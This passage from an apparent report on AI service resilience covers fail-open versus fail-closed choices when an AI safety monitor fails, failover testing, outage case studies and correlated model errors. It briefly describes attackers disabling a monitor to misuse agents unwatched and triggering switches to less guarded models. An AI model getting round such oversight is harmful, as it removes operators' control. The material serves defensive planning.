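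Bauer argues that until December 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback actually exists. This overstates the role of contracts in finance because, as Shelby points out, British rules and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already require financial firms to prepare for the loss of systems they depend on, including AI.

### Fail closed or fail open

If a monitor goes down and no person can take its place, the firm can either stop the AI (fail closed) and lose the service until the monitor is working again, or keep the AI running (fail open) and bear any harm the monitor would have prevented.

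Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and earn it $20,000. On an ordinary day the monitor blocks one seriously harmful action in every 100,000, or one every ten hours. If such an action costs $50,000 on average, running without the monitor costs $5,000 an hour, a quarter of the $20,000 lost by stopping the agents. Failing open is cheaper unless such an action costs more than $200,000 on average.

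The answer can reverse if an attacker disabled the monitor, since the attacker probably means to misuse the agents while nobody is watching. If that leads to one harmful action an hour, failing open costs $50,000 an hour and stopping the agents is much cheaper. The firm often won't know the cause in the first minutes, so it should fail closed wherever a single action could do irreversible damage.

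The type of human oversight can determine whether an AI system keeps running when its reviewers are unavailable. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in the AI's decisions, from a human on the loop, who watches an AI that works independently and steps in when needed. If a person must approve each decision, the system fails closed, meaning it stops when no reviewer is available. A system with a human on the loop fails open, continuing unsupervised unless somebody has built in an automatic stop. A firm that moves from the first arrangement to the second to save time should therefore reconsider what the system does when nobody is watching.

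| Response | What the AI may do | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Nothing until the monitor returns | Lost service and half-finished tasks | Agents that can move large sums, delete data or enter outside systems |
| Restrict | Read, draft and propose, while people approve each action | Slower service, limited by the number of reviewers | Work that can wait an hour |
| Fail open | Everything, with logs for later review | Harm that nobody notices in time | Low-stakes work whose mistakes staff can reverse |

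Restricting the AI requires far fewer reviewers than watching everything it does. If one in a hundred of the 10,000 hourly actions is risky enough to need approval, and each approval takes four minutes, approvals will occupy about seven people full time, and nine or ten could handle them without long delays. If the firm has only three reviewers, they can approve fewer than half of those actions and have to hold the rest.

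Stopping the AI does not always stop the activity it guards. When a bank's payment-screening model goes down, the bank still has to decide what to do with the payments. Holding them all keeps fraud out but may leave people without their wages, while releasing them all lets the fraud through. The bank could release payments below a certain amount and hold the larger ones, which limits the loss from any single fraud and lets most customers' payments go through.

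The firm can make these choices only if it knows that the monitor has failed. Monitors can degrade silently too. Shelby warns that a payment-monitoring model that drifts can fail open or closed without any outage. Tests with known answers help here as well. If the firm feeds the monitor a fake suspicious payment every ten minutes, it will learn within about ten minutes if the monitor starts missing such payments. However, the firm may still overlook a monitor that misses only the kinds of fraud it never tests.

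## Switching to the reserve and testing it

An organisation can have spare chips, a fallback model and trained overseers, and still lose its service because the switch to them goes wrong. Staff or software must detect the fault, decide to switch, redirect the traffic and restore users' data, then move the work back after the repair. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. In three, at Microsoft, Workday and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a backup or a safeguard failed or helped to cause the outage. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, points out that none of that week's outages was an attack, according to the organisations themselves.

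### Detecting the fault and deciding to switch

Monitoring software typically sends a service a small test request every few seconds. The usual fault at this stage is a false alarm. Suppose the software checks every ten seconds and a healthy service fails 1% of checks by chance. If a single failure triggers the switch, the firm will switch needlessly about 86 times a day. Waiting for three failures in a row reduces this to about once every four months, but delays detection of a real outage by 20 seconds. A congested network can make several checks fail together, so the firm should also run checks from a second location.

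The alarm that warns of a failure may itself be broken. After a router upgrade disrupted US air traffic in 2009, the FAA found that the system for warning engineers about overloaded routers had failed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Finding out why a service is down can take hours. Microsoft 365, a suite of email and office software, began to fail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that the cause was unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic. If a customer with a four-hour impact tolerance had waited for that diagnosis before switching, it would have had one hour left.

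Software can decide to switch within seconds, while a person might need 15 minutes. For a service with six real outages a year, waiting for a person adds 90 minutes of downtime a year. If automatic switching causes two false alarms a month and each disrupts users for two minutes, the disruption totals only 48 minutes a year. A person should still make the decision if a needless switch could destroy data, or if an attacker might provoke one.

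### Redirecting traffic and restoring data

While traffic is moving to the reserve, two systems may both act as the main one, which engineers call split brain. This can happen when the link between the main system and the reserve breaks but both still work. The reserve's software treats the lost contact as a failure of the main system and takes over, while the main system keeps running. Two copies of an AI agent might then refund the same customer twice or make conflicting changes to one record.

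Engineers can prevent the main system and the reserve from running at the same time by using a permission that expires. The main system may work only while at least two of three separate machines keep renewing its permission, say every ten seconds, and the reserve may start only after that permission has run out. Each new main system also gets a higher number than the last, and the database rejects commands that carry an old number. A main system that froze for a minute therefore can't resume work after the reserve has replaced it.

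Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software, had a related problem on 13 November, although its main system had not failed. According to customer notices quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Workday Down?*, disaster-recovery services unexpectedly connected to the live production databases during a test, leaving some data "in an inconsistent state". Workday put some of its systems into maintenance mode, so employees at affected firms could not clock in or check their pay. User reports of trouble began at about 3:45 p.m. Eastern time. Service returned about 19 hours later, at around 11 a.m. the next day, according to Hollywood Life's *Workday Outage*.

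The notices don't explain how the data became inconsistent, but two sets of services writing to the same databases could have caused it. A firm can guard against this by having the production database reject the reserve's credentials until somebody formally starts a failover.

Even a correct switch can lose data, because the reserve's copy is usually slightly out of date. If the copy lags by 20 seconds and the service saves 50 changes a second, the switch can lose 1,000 changes. The main system could wait for the reserve to store each change, but then every save takes longer, and a broken link to the reserve can stop the main system. The delay may be worth accepting for payments and for the log of an agent's actions, but not for chat histories.

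Work still waiting in a queue is easier to protect. During the November outage, Microsoft extended the retry period for messages in Exchange Online, its email service, from 24 to 48 hours, and found that no business messages were permanently lost. The main outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and the backlog took longer to clear, so 24 hours might not have been enough. An AI service can queue batch jobs in the same way, but not a chat whose user is waiting for an answer.

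### When waiting requests prevent recovery

Microsoft 365 has two separate gateways, groups of servers that handle users' connections, and its services can move from one to the other. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports how Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, explained the outage. In July, the company began installing a fix with a hidden bug that made servers stop responding under certain loads. The bug caused no trouble for over three months. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the chat and meeting service, moved from the alternative gateway to the primary one, which also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the primary gateway's server capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated fault.

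Servers began to stop responding at the peak of US traffic. Microsoft's software redirected their requests to healthy servers, which normally protects the service but this time spread the failure, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). Suppose 100 servers share work that would fill 70 of them, and a bug makes servers stop responding at 85% load. Eighteen would have to fail before the others reached that load, but if 14 were already out of service, four more failures would be enough to make the rest fail too.

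Microsoft had divided the gateway into regional partitions so that a failure in one could not spread to another. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a separate fault disabled these safeguards and that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. El Cronista, citing Microsoft's later report, applies the 80% figure only to North America.

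When Microsoft engineers restarted servers, the waiting requests arrived all at once and the servers failed again. This resembles a metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its original cause is gone. Microsoft's restarted servers still had the original bug, but retries alone can keep a healthy system down.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, normally gets 800, and answers them in order. Users' software stops waiting for an answer after ten seconds and resends the request, up to three times. If a short fault leaves more than 10,000 requests in the queue, the servers spend all their time on requests that have already timed out. Each request is then sent four times, which raises the load to 3,200 a second, so the queue keeps growing. A reserve can get stuck in the same way if users' software keeps retrying while the reserve's model loads. AI services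 can waste especially large amounts of computing time this way, because a server may keep generating a long answer after the user has given up.

To recover, the firm has to reduce the load. If it admits only 200 new requests a second, retries bring the total to at most 800, and the queue shrinks by at least 200 a second. A backlog of 60,000 then clears within five minutes, and the firm can gradually let the other users back. It could also prevent the problem by allowing retries for only one request in ten, which would limit the total to 880 a second.

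Microsoft's engineers also had to remove the bug, but their normal tools could not quickly reverse a months-old change. They took servers out of service in groups, restarted and patched them, restarted them again and gradually restored traffic. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), Teams and the file services OneDrive and SharePoint recovered sooner by moving to other infrastructure. Exchange Online could not move, so email had no working reserve.

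Failback, the switch back to the main system, can also cause an overload. Lamanna calls the earlier Teams move a failover, but IBTimes Australia describes it as a switch back to the primary gateway, which would make it a failback. An organisation should therefore treat failback as a second failover. It should first copy back any data that changed while the reserve was in use, then move perhaps a tenth of the traffic at a time, and keep the reserve running until the main system has handled a daily peak.

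### The backup in the FAA ground stop

The FAA had a backup when it stopped departures across the United States on 13 November. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician from its contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the primary fibre-optic line had a fault. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying that the technician forced the change through and set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line". By this account, a flood of signals began on the backup line and overwhelmed the network.

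Air traffic controllers had backup lines, but at 17 of the 22 regional centres both the primary and backup lines became unreliable at times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers used them to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air.

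WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the first instability at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and the order to stop departures 18 minutes later, at 3:54. The order reserved what remained of the system for planes that could not wait. Officials lifted it at 8:15 p.m., after technicians had blocked traffic from two suspect sites and stabilised the network.

The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the newer type, believes its router worked as the installer had configured it. Cisco, which made the older type, wrote in a postmortem that L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong parts of the network and had prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the problem.

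### The case against rarely used fallbacks

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson's guidance for software engineers at Amazon, advises against most fallbacks. A fallback here is a different way of doing the work, such as a second method that runs only when the first fails. Code that seldom runs gets little testing, so its bugs stay hidden until an emergency, when the load is also unusual. Gabrielson gives the example of an early feature of Amazon's shop that showed delivery times. Web servers read the times from a cache and queried a database directly if the cache failed. When the caches failed together, the direct queries overwhelmed the database and turned a small loss into a much larger outage. Gabrielson prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to run every path all the time so that engineers find faults on ordinary days.

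Air traffic control offers several examples of neglected backups. In September 2026 a circuit failed at a regional facility, and operators discovered that a construction crew had severed 600 feet of the only backup fibre line. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights, according to Demirjian's *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system*. A year earlier, the FAA partly blamed L3Harris for a five-hour ground stop in Dallas, saying the company had not made sure that the redundant systems worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* reports that the main radar line for Newark airport failed three times in spring 2025, and that the backup took over immediately only the third time.

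Constant use would probably have exposed these faults earlier, but it tests a system only under everyday conditions. Microsoft's gateways were in constant use and moving services between them was routine, yet the bug went unnoticed for more than three months. Similarly, a fallback model that handles 2% of requests every day may still lack the chips to take the other 98%.

Some emergencies leave no running path, as when a government bars every model the firm runs, or the firm stops trusting them. The firm may then need a stored model or people to take over. Running every path all the time also requires hot standbys, which many firms can't afford. Gabrielson's advice is therefore a good reason to keep the reserve in daily use where possible, but not a reason to go without a reserve that would sit idle. An idle reserve does need regular tests.

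### Ways of testing a reserve

| Method | What staff do | What it can find | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Talk through an emergency without touching the service | Missing phone numbers, unclear authority | False confidence in untested equipment |
| Scheduled live switch | Move real traffic to the reserve and back | Expired keys, too few chips, faults in failback | An outage if the reserve fails |
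| Fault injection | Break something on purpose, such as stopping a server or delaying replies | Silent alarms, switches that do not start | The fault may spread |
| A day without the AI | Do the work by hand or with fixed rules | Lost skills, too few staff | Slower service and human errors |

A test of the reserve must resemble the emergency. Microsoft's load tests missed the July bug because they used different traffic and ran mostly on older machines with fewer processor cores, while the bug was worse on newer machines, which had more cores. An AI firm should therefore replay recorded traffic, including long conversations and the busiest hour, on the type of chip its reserve uses.

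People can also read too much into a long record of success. Technicians had installed the type of router involved in the FAA's failure at least 68 times without trouble. Even if all those sites had been alike, 68 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.3%, at 95% confidence. A reserve that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row.

Fault injection also works on people. Casner and colleagues made airline pilots' instruments fail without warning in a simulator. A table-top exercise could not have shown how the pilots reacted to the surprise, because they would have known a failure was coming.

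The Microsoft outage left some British hospitals without their usual software for a day. Some staff went back to paper records, but the outage also led to cancelled operations and delayed urgent referrals. A firm can find such problems with less disruption by trying the manual process first in one department, on a day when staff can turn the software back on.

How often to test depends on how quickly reserves break and how dangerous the tests are. Suppose a reserve breaks unnoticed λ times a year, and staff test and repair it every T years. If T is short, the reserve is broken for about λT/2 of the time. With one breakage a year, that is 4% with monthly tests and 1% with weekly ones. The approximation is too rough for yearly tests, which would leave the reserve broken 37% of the time.

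But as Workday found, a test can itself cause an outage. Let c be the average number of hours lost per test and D the number of hours a year that the main system is down. The expected loss in hours per year is then:

c/T + λTD/2

If one test in 500 causes a 19-hour outage, c is 0.038. With D at ten hours, the expected loss is about 0.9 hours a year with monthly tests and about 2.1 with weekly tests, because the extra tests cause more downtime than they prevent. The best interval is √(2c/(λD)), or about 32 days in this case. If only one test in 5,000 caused such an outage, the best interval would be about ten days, so safer tests are worth running more often. A firm can make tests safer by starting with 1% of users, having software stop the test when errors rise, and keeping on hand the people who can reverse it. It should run the first tests at a quiet hour but later ones at peak, since Microsoft's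 bug appeared only then.

### A test plan for one service

Suppose a bank uses a rented AI model to screen up to 3,000 payments an hour, and can tolerate four hours without screening. It has a warm standby cluster in another region, a smaller fallback model that runs there, and four trained reviewers on each shift. The following plan tests each reserve separately. The figures are invented, and a real bank would replace them with its own.

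| Reserve | Test | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby compute | Start the cluster, replay an hour of peak traffic, then switch live payments to it for an hour and back | Monthly, once a quarter at peak | Ready within 30 minutes; 99% of replayed payments screened within two seconds; exactly one decision recorded for each live payment |
| Fallback model | Screen 400 past frauds and 5,000 honest payments | Weekly and after every update | At least 352 frauds caught; at most 38 honest payments held |
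| Backup oversight | Disable the monitor on a copy of the service without warning, and feed in 20 fake frauds | Quarterly | Somebody notices within 30 minutes and stops the model within five more; four reviewers at work within an hour; at least 18 frauds caught |

Requiring exactly one decision per payment catches both lost data and split brain. If the live test begins with 1,500 payments and ends with 1,498 decisions, the switch lost two. If it ends with 1,503, both systems were screening payments at the same time.

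The fallback model's pass marks are stricter than the bank's actual requirements because a model slightly below standard could meet those requirements by chance. The bank wants the model to catch at least 85% of frauds, or 340 out of 400, but the pass mark is 352. A model that catches exactly 85% would score that high only about one time in twenty. Similarly, the bank can accept up to 1% of honest payments being mistaken for fraud, or 50 out of 5,000, but the test allows only 38.

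The 1% limit depends on how many held payments the reviewers can check. At peak it means 30 held payments an hour, and if each takes four minutes, checking them would keep two people fully busy. Four reviewers can manage that without long delays. If the model held 2%, all four would be busy all the time and the queue would grow.

One test with twenty fake frauds is too small to judge the reviewers. A team that catches only 80% of frauds would catch at least 18 of the 20 about one time in five, so the bank should also add up the results over the year.

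Once a year, the bank should block its own access to the main model without warning staff and run the whole failover, including failback. It should aim to restore normal screening within three hours of the block, an hour less than the tolerance allows. On another day, it should screen payments using only fixed rules and staff. If a reserve fails its test, the bank should plan as if it didn't have that reserve until the reserve passes a retest.

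## Keeping the reserve independent of what it backs up

A reserve can pass every test and still fail in an emergency, because the event that stops the main system may stop the reserve too. A planned switch to the reserve seldom reveals this, because the company's login service, network and staff are all working during the test, and nobody notices that the reserve needs them. The beta-factor model represents such common-cause failures with a single number, but engineers have to find out what the two systems share before they can lower it.

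### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok failed within an hour and a half of one another. xAI belongs to SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

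| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, more errors later | A routing error |

A Claude customer with ChatGPT as the fallback could use it for the first 80 minutes of the Claude outage. For the next 34 minutes, some users had neither service. A customer with Grok as the fallback would have lost both for almost the whole outage. Switching to an older Claude model would not have helped at first either. Anthropic's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), listed models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1 as affected. By 15:25, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still affected.

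The case for a shared cause is strongest for Claude and Grok. In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The two outages began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). But Anthropic has not said that a fault in Memphis caused its outage. Grok may also run in a different building from Claude. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk said SpaceXAI had moved its training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1, though he was speaking of training, not of where Grok answered its users. Even if the buildings are separate, they could share power or network equipment.

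OpenAI's outage fits less well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside supplier when WIRED asked them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. CircleID points out that the three could still depend on something that no public status page covers.

Some users on X suggested another link, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra traffic, and ChatGPT kept working for the first 80 minutes, when a rush of new users should already have begun. A surge could still have exposed a routing fault. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its traffic for that morning.

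The three outages are unlikely to have overlapped by chance alone. If each provider had 24 three-hour outages a year at random times, close to the yearly downtime implied by Claude's API figures in June, all three would overlap about once every 200 years. But outages probably cluster in American working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. If they all fell within 2,000 working hours a year, all three would overlap about once every 11 years. If one fault in Memphis did stop both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's outage would need a separate explanation. Under the same working-hours assumption, the chance of an unrelated OpenAI outage overlapping with theirs is about 7%.

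Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes an earlier case, a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity were all down, again without an established common cause. CircleID observes that separate failures in the same few hours do much the same harm as a shared one to a customer whose whole plan is to switch between such services.

### When several customers count on the same spare capacity

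Customers plan their reserves separately, so they could overload a fallback provider by all switching to it at once, whether or not users overloaded ChatGPT in September. Suppose three AI providers each have a capacity of 36 units and a load of 30, and one fails. The other two have six spare units each, so together they can take 12 of the failed provider's 30 units. The remaining 18 units, or 60%, go unserved, even though every customer had planned a fallback.

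This can happen without anyone lying. If ten customers of the failed provider use three units each and all name the same fallback, that provider could truthfully tell each of them that it has room. But its six spare units would cover only two of the ten, so 80% of the displaced work would go unserved while the third provider's spare units sat idle.

The 60% figure also depends on the surviving providers serving their own customers first. If they treat all requests alike, there are 90 units of demand for 72 units of capacity, and one request in five fails for everybody. Retries would then add to the load and could bring down the surviving providers too.

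With n equal providers that each run at a share u of their capacity, the others can take this share of a failed provider's load:

S = (n − 1)(1 − u)/u, up to a maximum of 1

In the example, u is 30/36, or 83%, and S is 40%. S reaches 100% only if u is at most (n − 1)/n, which is 67% for three providers. Each would then need 45 units of capacity for its load of 30. With five providers, 37.5 units each would be enough, because the extra work would be split among four other providers instead of two.

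A customer can't see u and has no reason to expect a provider to keep it low for other companies' emergencies. The customer can ask how many customers have named the provider as their fallback and how many of them depend on the same main provider. If the provider has promised the same capacity to ten customers, each gets about a tenth of it when all ten call on it at once, and nearly all of it if they never do so together. The same applies inside one company, for instance when two departments both plan to take over the training cluster.

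### The layers where a fault can reach both systems

SiliconANGLE's *From resilience to survivability* (2026), a column by the analyst Zeus Kerravala, advises companies to list everything the main system and its backup share, such as cloud regions, login providers, domain names, the tools that install software, and operations staff. The list is sound, but the column's claim that ordinary backups are no longer enough comes partly from a seller, because the column discusses an announcement by Equinix, a data-centre company whose sites host a product for this purpose.

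Shared software is easy to miss when the machines are far apart. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes OpenAI's account of an outage of about four hours in December 2024. OpenAI had just installed a telemetry system to collect data on how its machines were running. The system made thousands of machines in each large cluster send demanding requests at the same moment, which overwhelmed the control software in most of the large clusters. A spare cluster with the same telemetry would have failed too, however distant. Updating the reserve a week after the main system takes almost no extra effort and guards against faults like this, though not against one like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for months.

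| Layer | A failure there | Cheapest way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and site | Drones hit three Amazon data centres in two Gulf countries in March 2026 | Keep a copy of the weights in another region, on another power grid |
| Cloud provider and its control software | New telemetry disabled control software across OpenAI's large clusters in December 2024 | Store weights, data and set-up scripts with a second cloud, and rent chips there for tests |
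| Chip type and driver | A compiler bug on Google's TPU chips disturbed some Claude models' choice of words in August 2025 | Update the reserve's drivers and compilers later than the main system's |
| Network and domain names | A faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet in October 2021, along with many of the tools for repairing them | Register a second domain name elsewhere and tell staff and customers in advance |
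| Login system | A fault in Google's login service kept users out of Gmail and YouTube for about 47 minutes in December 2020 | Create two emergency accounts that don't use the company login |
| Model developer | Several generations of Claude failed together on 3 September 2026 | Send a small share of daily requests to a rival's model |
| Training data | Models from different developers give the same wrong answers in tests | Compare the models' mistakes before choosing a fallback |
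| Staff | A technician who didn't know that the FAA's primary line was faulty disrupted its backup line | Forbid changes to one system while the other is faulty or under repair |
| Legal jurisdiction | A US directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Store an open-weight model from a developer in another country |

These measures are cheap because several prepare only a cold standby and others give only partial protection. Updating the reserve's drivers later than the main system's, for instance, doesn't help if the chip has a design fault. To guard against that, the firm needs its model to run on a second type of chip. Anthropic already runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but a firm that hosts one small fallback model would have to compile and test it for both types.

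Making one layer of a reserve independent does not make the other layers independent. Thoughtworks suggests renting the same model from another host, which avoids adapting prompts to a different model. The notices of 3 September list only Anthropic's own website, programs and API, so Claude on another company's cloud may well have kept working. But a second host would not have helped when Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

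Logins need particular attention because staff use them to start almost every other reserve. Todd Thiemann of Omdia told ITPro that AI agents add to the problem because they have their own service accounts and API keys, and the identity provider behind these can become critical to recovery. A firm can test whether a reserve depends on its ordinary login by blocking that login for an hour and seeing whether the reserve still starts. To survive an attack as well as a fault, emergency accounts must be inaccessible to someone who has stolen the ordinary credentials.

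A supplier can also create a shared layer without telling its customers. A firm that chose Grok as its fallback for Claude in April 2026 was relying on two developers that each arranged their own compute. After the Colossus lease in May, both may have depended on the same site in Memphis, although the firm had changed nothing. A list of shared layers therefore goes out of date, and the firm should check it whenever a supplier announces a large compute deal.

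### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can run in different countries on different chips and still get the same questions wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect in three sets of models, with 349, 71 and 20 models respectively. For the two larger sets, it counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

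Two models from Meta, one built on the other, gave matching answers on 97% of the questions they both failed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although nobody had publicly stated any direct relationship between them. Both had failed on about 22% of all questions, so the match didn't come from just a few unusual questions. A customer who used one to back up the other would have had separate contracts with two developers but nearly the same mistakes from both models.

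The study also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Upgrading both the main model and its fallback may therefore make them less independent, even if each gives better answers.

Recent models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Less accurate models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't explain the result alone. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

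Mistakes that the second model shares with the main one do little harm during an outage, because customers get roughly the same errors as before. They matter far more when the firm has stopped trusting the main model's answers or uses the second model to check them.

A firm might have a second model, the checker, answer every question again and send disagreements to a person. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions with four options. If their errors are independent, the checker will also be wrong on about ten of the 100 questions the main model gets wrong, and will give the same wrong answer on about three, so the firm catches 97 errors. If the checker is instead wrong on 60 of those 100 and picks the same wrong answer 87% of the time, 52 errors pass unnoticed and the firm catches 48. The 60 is a made-up figure, but a firm can measure the real one by giving both models questions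 with known answers.

The same test can show that the best fallback and the best checker are different models. Suppose the main model fails on 100 cases. Candidate A also fails on 60 of them and candidate B on 40, but A is slightly more accurate overall. A is then the better replacement during an outage, and B is probably the better checker.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program and taking the majority output. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and failures are independent, two given versions will fail together once in a million cases.

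John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. All worked from the same specification, without cooperating. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases. Every version was right on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed.

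Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several students made mistakes in the same places without copying from one another.

The factor of ten comes from students working on one problem, so it doesn't carry over to a commercial AI service, though the direction of the effect probably does. Language models have even more in common than those students, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

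The experiment implies that an input that makes the main system fail is more likely than other inputs to make the reserve fail. Suppose an oddly formatted document crashes the software serving the main model. A router that resends every failed request will send the document to the reserve, which may crash too. The router should set aside any request that has already crashed one server, so that a person can look at it.

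This favours checking a model with a different kind of method rather than another program of the same kind. A database lookup can confirm that an account number exists, and ordinary arithmetic can confirm that an invoice adds up, whatever misconceptions the model has learned. The study of Colombian law likewise concludes that more reliable answers will have to come from better models or from tying answers to source documents (grounding), not from consensus. Lookups can't check everything in a legal opinion or a medical summary, so a second model that catches 48 errors in 100 is still worth having for these, provided the firm doesn't assume it catches 97.

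### What independence costs

Every separate layer needs people who understand it. Thoughtworks doubts that a second model provider is always worth the extra complexity, because a firm with two providers needs a set of tests for each model to check that the system still works with it. A team that practises recovery once a month will practise on each platform only every other month if it has two. The firm must also either give up or build twice any features that work with just one provider, such as a cloud's built-in link between its storage, logins and models.

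A reserve improves availability because the service stops only when both systems are down, but it also adds a second system to secure, and either one could leak the firm's data. If each provider independently has a 1% chance a year of exposing that data, using two nearly doubles the risk, to 1.99%.

A main provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 44 hours a year. If a fallback provider is available 99% of the time and fails independently, and switching always works, the service is down for only 26 minutes a year. If switching works four times in five, the service is down for about nine hours, still 35 hours less than with no fallback. A badly run second provider, however, can make the service less reliable.

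The router and the switching rules can fail too, and every request passes through them, even when both providers are working. If they cause more than 35 hours of trouble a year, the firm would be better off without the fallback. A competent team should stay well below that. With a main provider at 99.9%, however, the fallback saves only about seven hours a year, so a single 19-hour mistake like Workday's would cancel almost three years of benefit.

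Some firms add a second provider in a way that can only reduce availability. If a service uses one provider's model to write an answer and another's to check it, and won't release unchecked answers, it works only when both providers are up. With the same two providers, it would be down for about 131 hours a year instead of 44. The extra checking may be worth the added downtime, but it doesn't give the firm a reserve.

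### Which layers to separate first

Most organisations cannot afford to separate all nine layers, so they should begin with what staff need to start the reserve, usually emergency logins, a second network address, and contact details stored outside the company's own systems. These are cheap, and without them staff may be unable to use the more expensive reserves when they need them.

For each remaining layer, a firm can divide the yearly cost of separation by the hours of disruption it would prevent, counting only hours beyond the impact tolerance, and start with the layer where the cost per hour is lowest. The example below uses invented failure rates and costs for a firm whose main and fallback models come from one American developer and run at one site, in one cloud, under one login.

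| Layer | Failures that hit both systems | Hours lost each time | Yearly cost of separating it | Cost per hour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal jurisdiction | One in 10 years | 430 | $100,000 | $2,300 |
| Login system | One in 5 years | 10 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Model developer | One a year | 6 | $40,000 | $6,700 |
| Site | One in 4 years | 12 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Cloud provider | One in 10 years | 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

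If an hour of disruption costs the firm $50,000, every separation except the second cloud is worth buying. A separate jurisdiction costs the least per avoided hour because a single suspension as long as Fable 5's lasts 430 hours, but that row depends on a guess about how often governments issue such orders. If one comes once in 100 years, each avoided hour costs $23,000, and a separate jurisdiction becomes worse value than a separate site. The emergency login is a safer choice because it would pay for itself even if the login system failed only once in 50 years.

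The firm should redo the table after each purchase, because one measure can cover several layers. An open-weight model from another country, running on the firm's own machines, also protects against an outage at the American developer. If that model can start in time, spending $40,000 on a rival's model adds little further protection.

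## Cyberattacks on the reserve itself

Separating a reserve from the main system protects it from shared faults, but an attacker who wants to keep an organisation's systems down or extort a ransom has good reason to look for another way into the reserve. Attackers can disable the reserve first, let it copy a compromise from the main system, enter it through an unpatched vulnerability, trigger a switch to a weaker or less guarded model, or drive up demand until the reserve is used up.

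### Disabling the reserve first

The best evidence comes from ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Criminals earn less from victims who can restore their files from backups, so they attack the backups too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in its #StopRansomware guide that many kinds of ransomware search for backups they can reach and delete or encrypt them.

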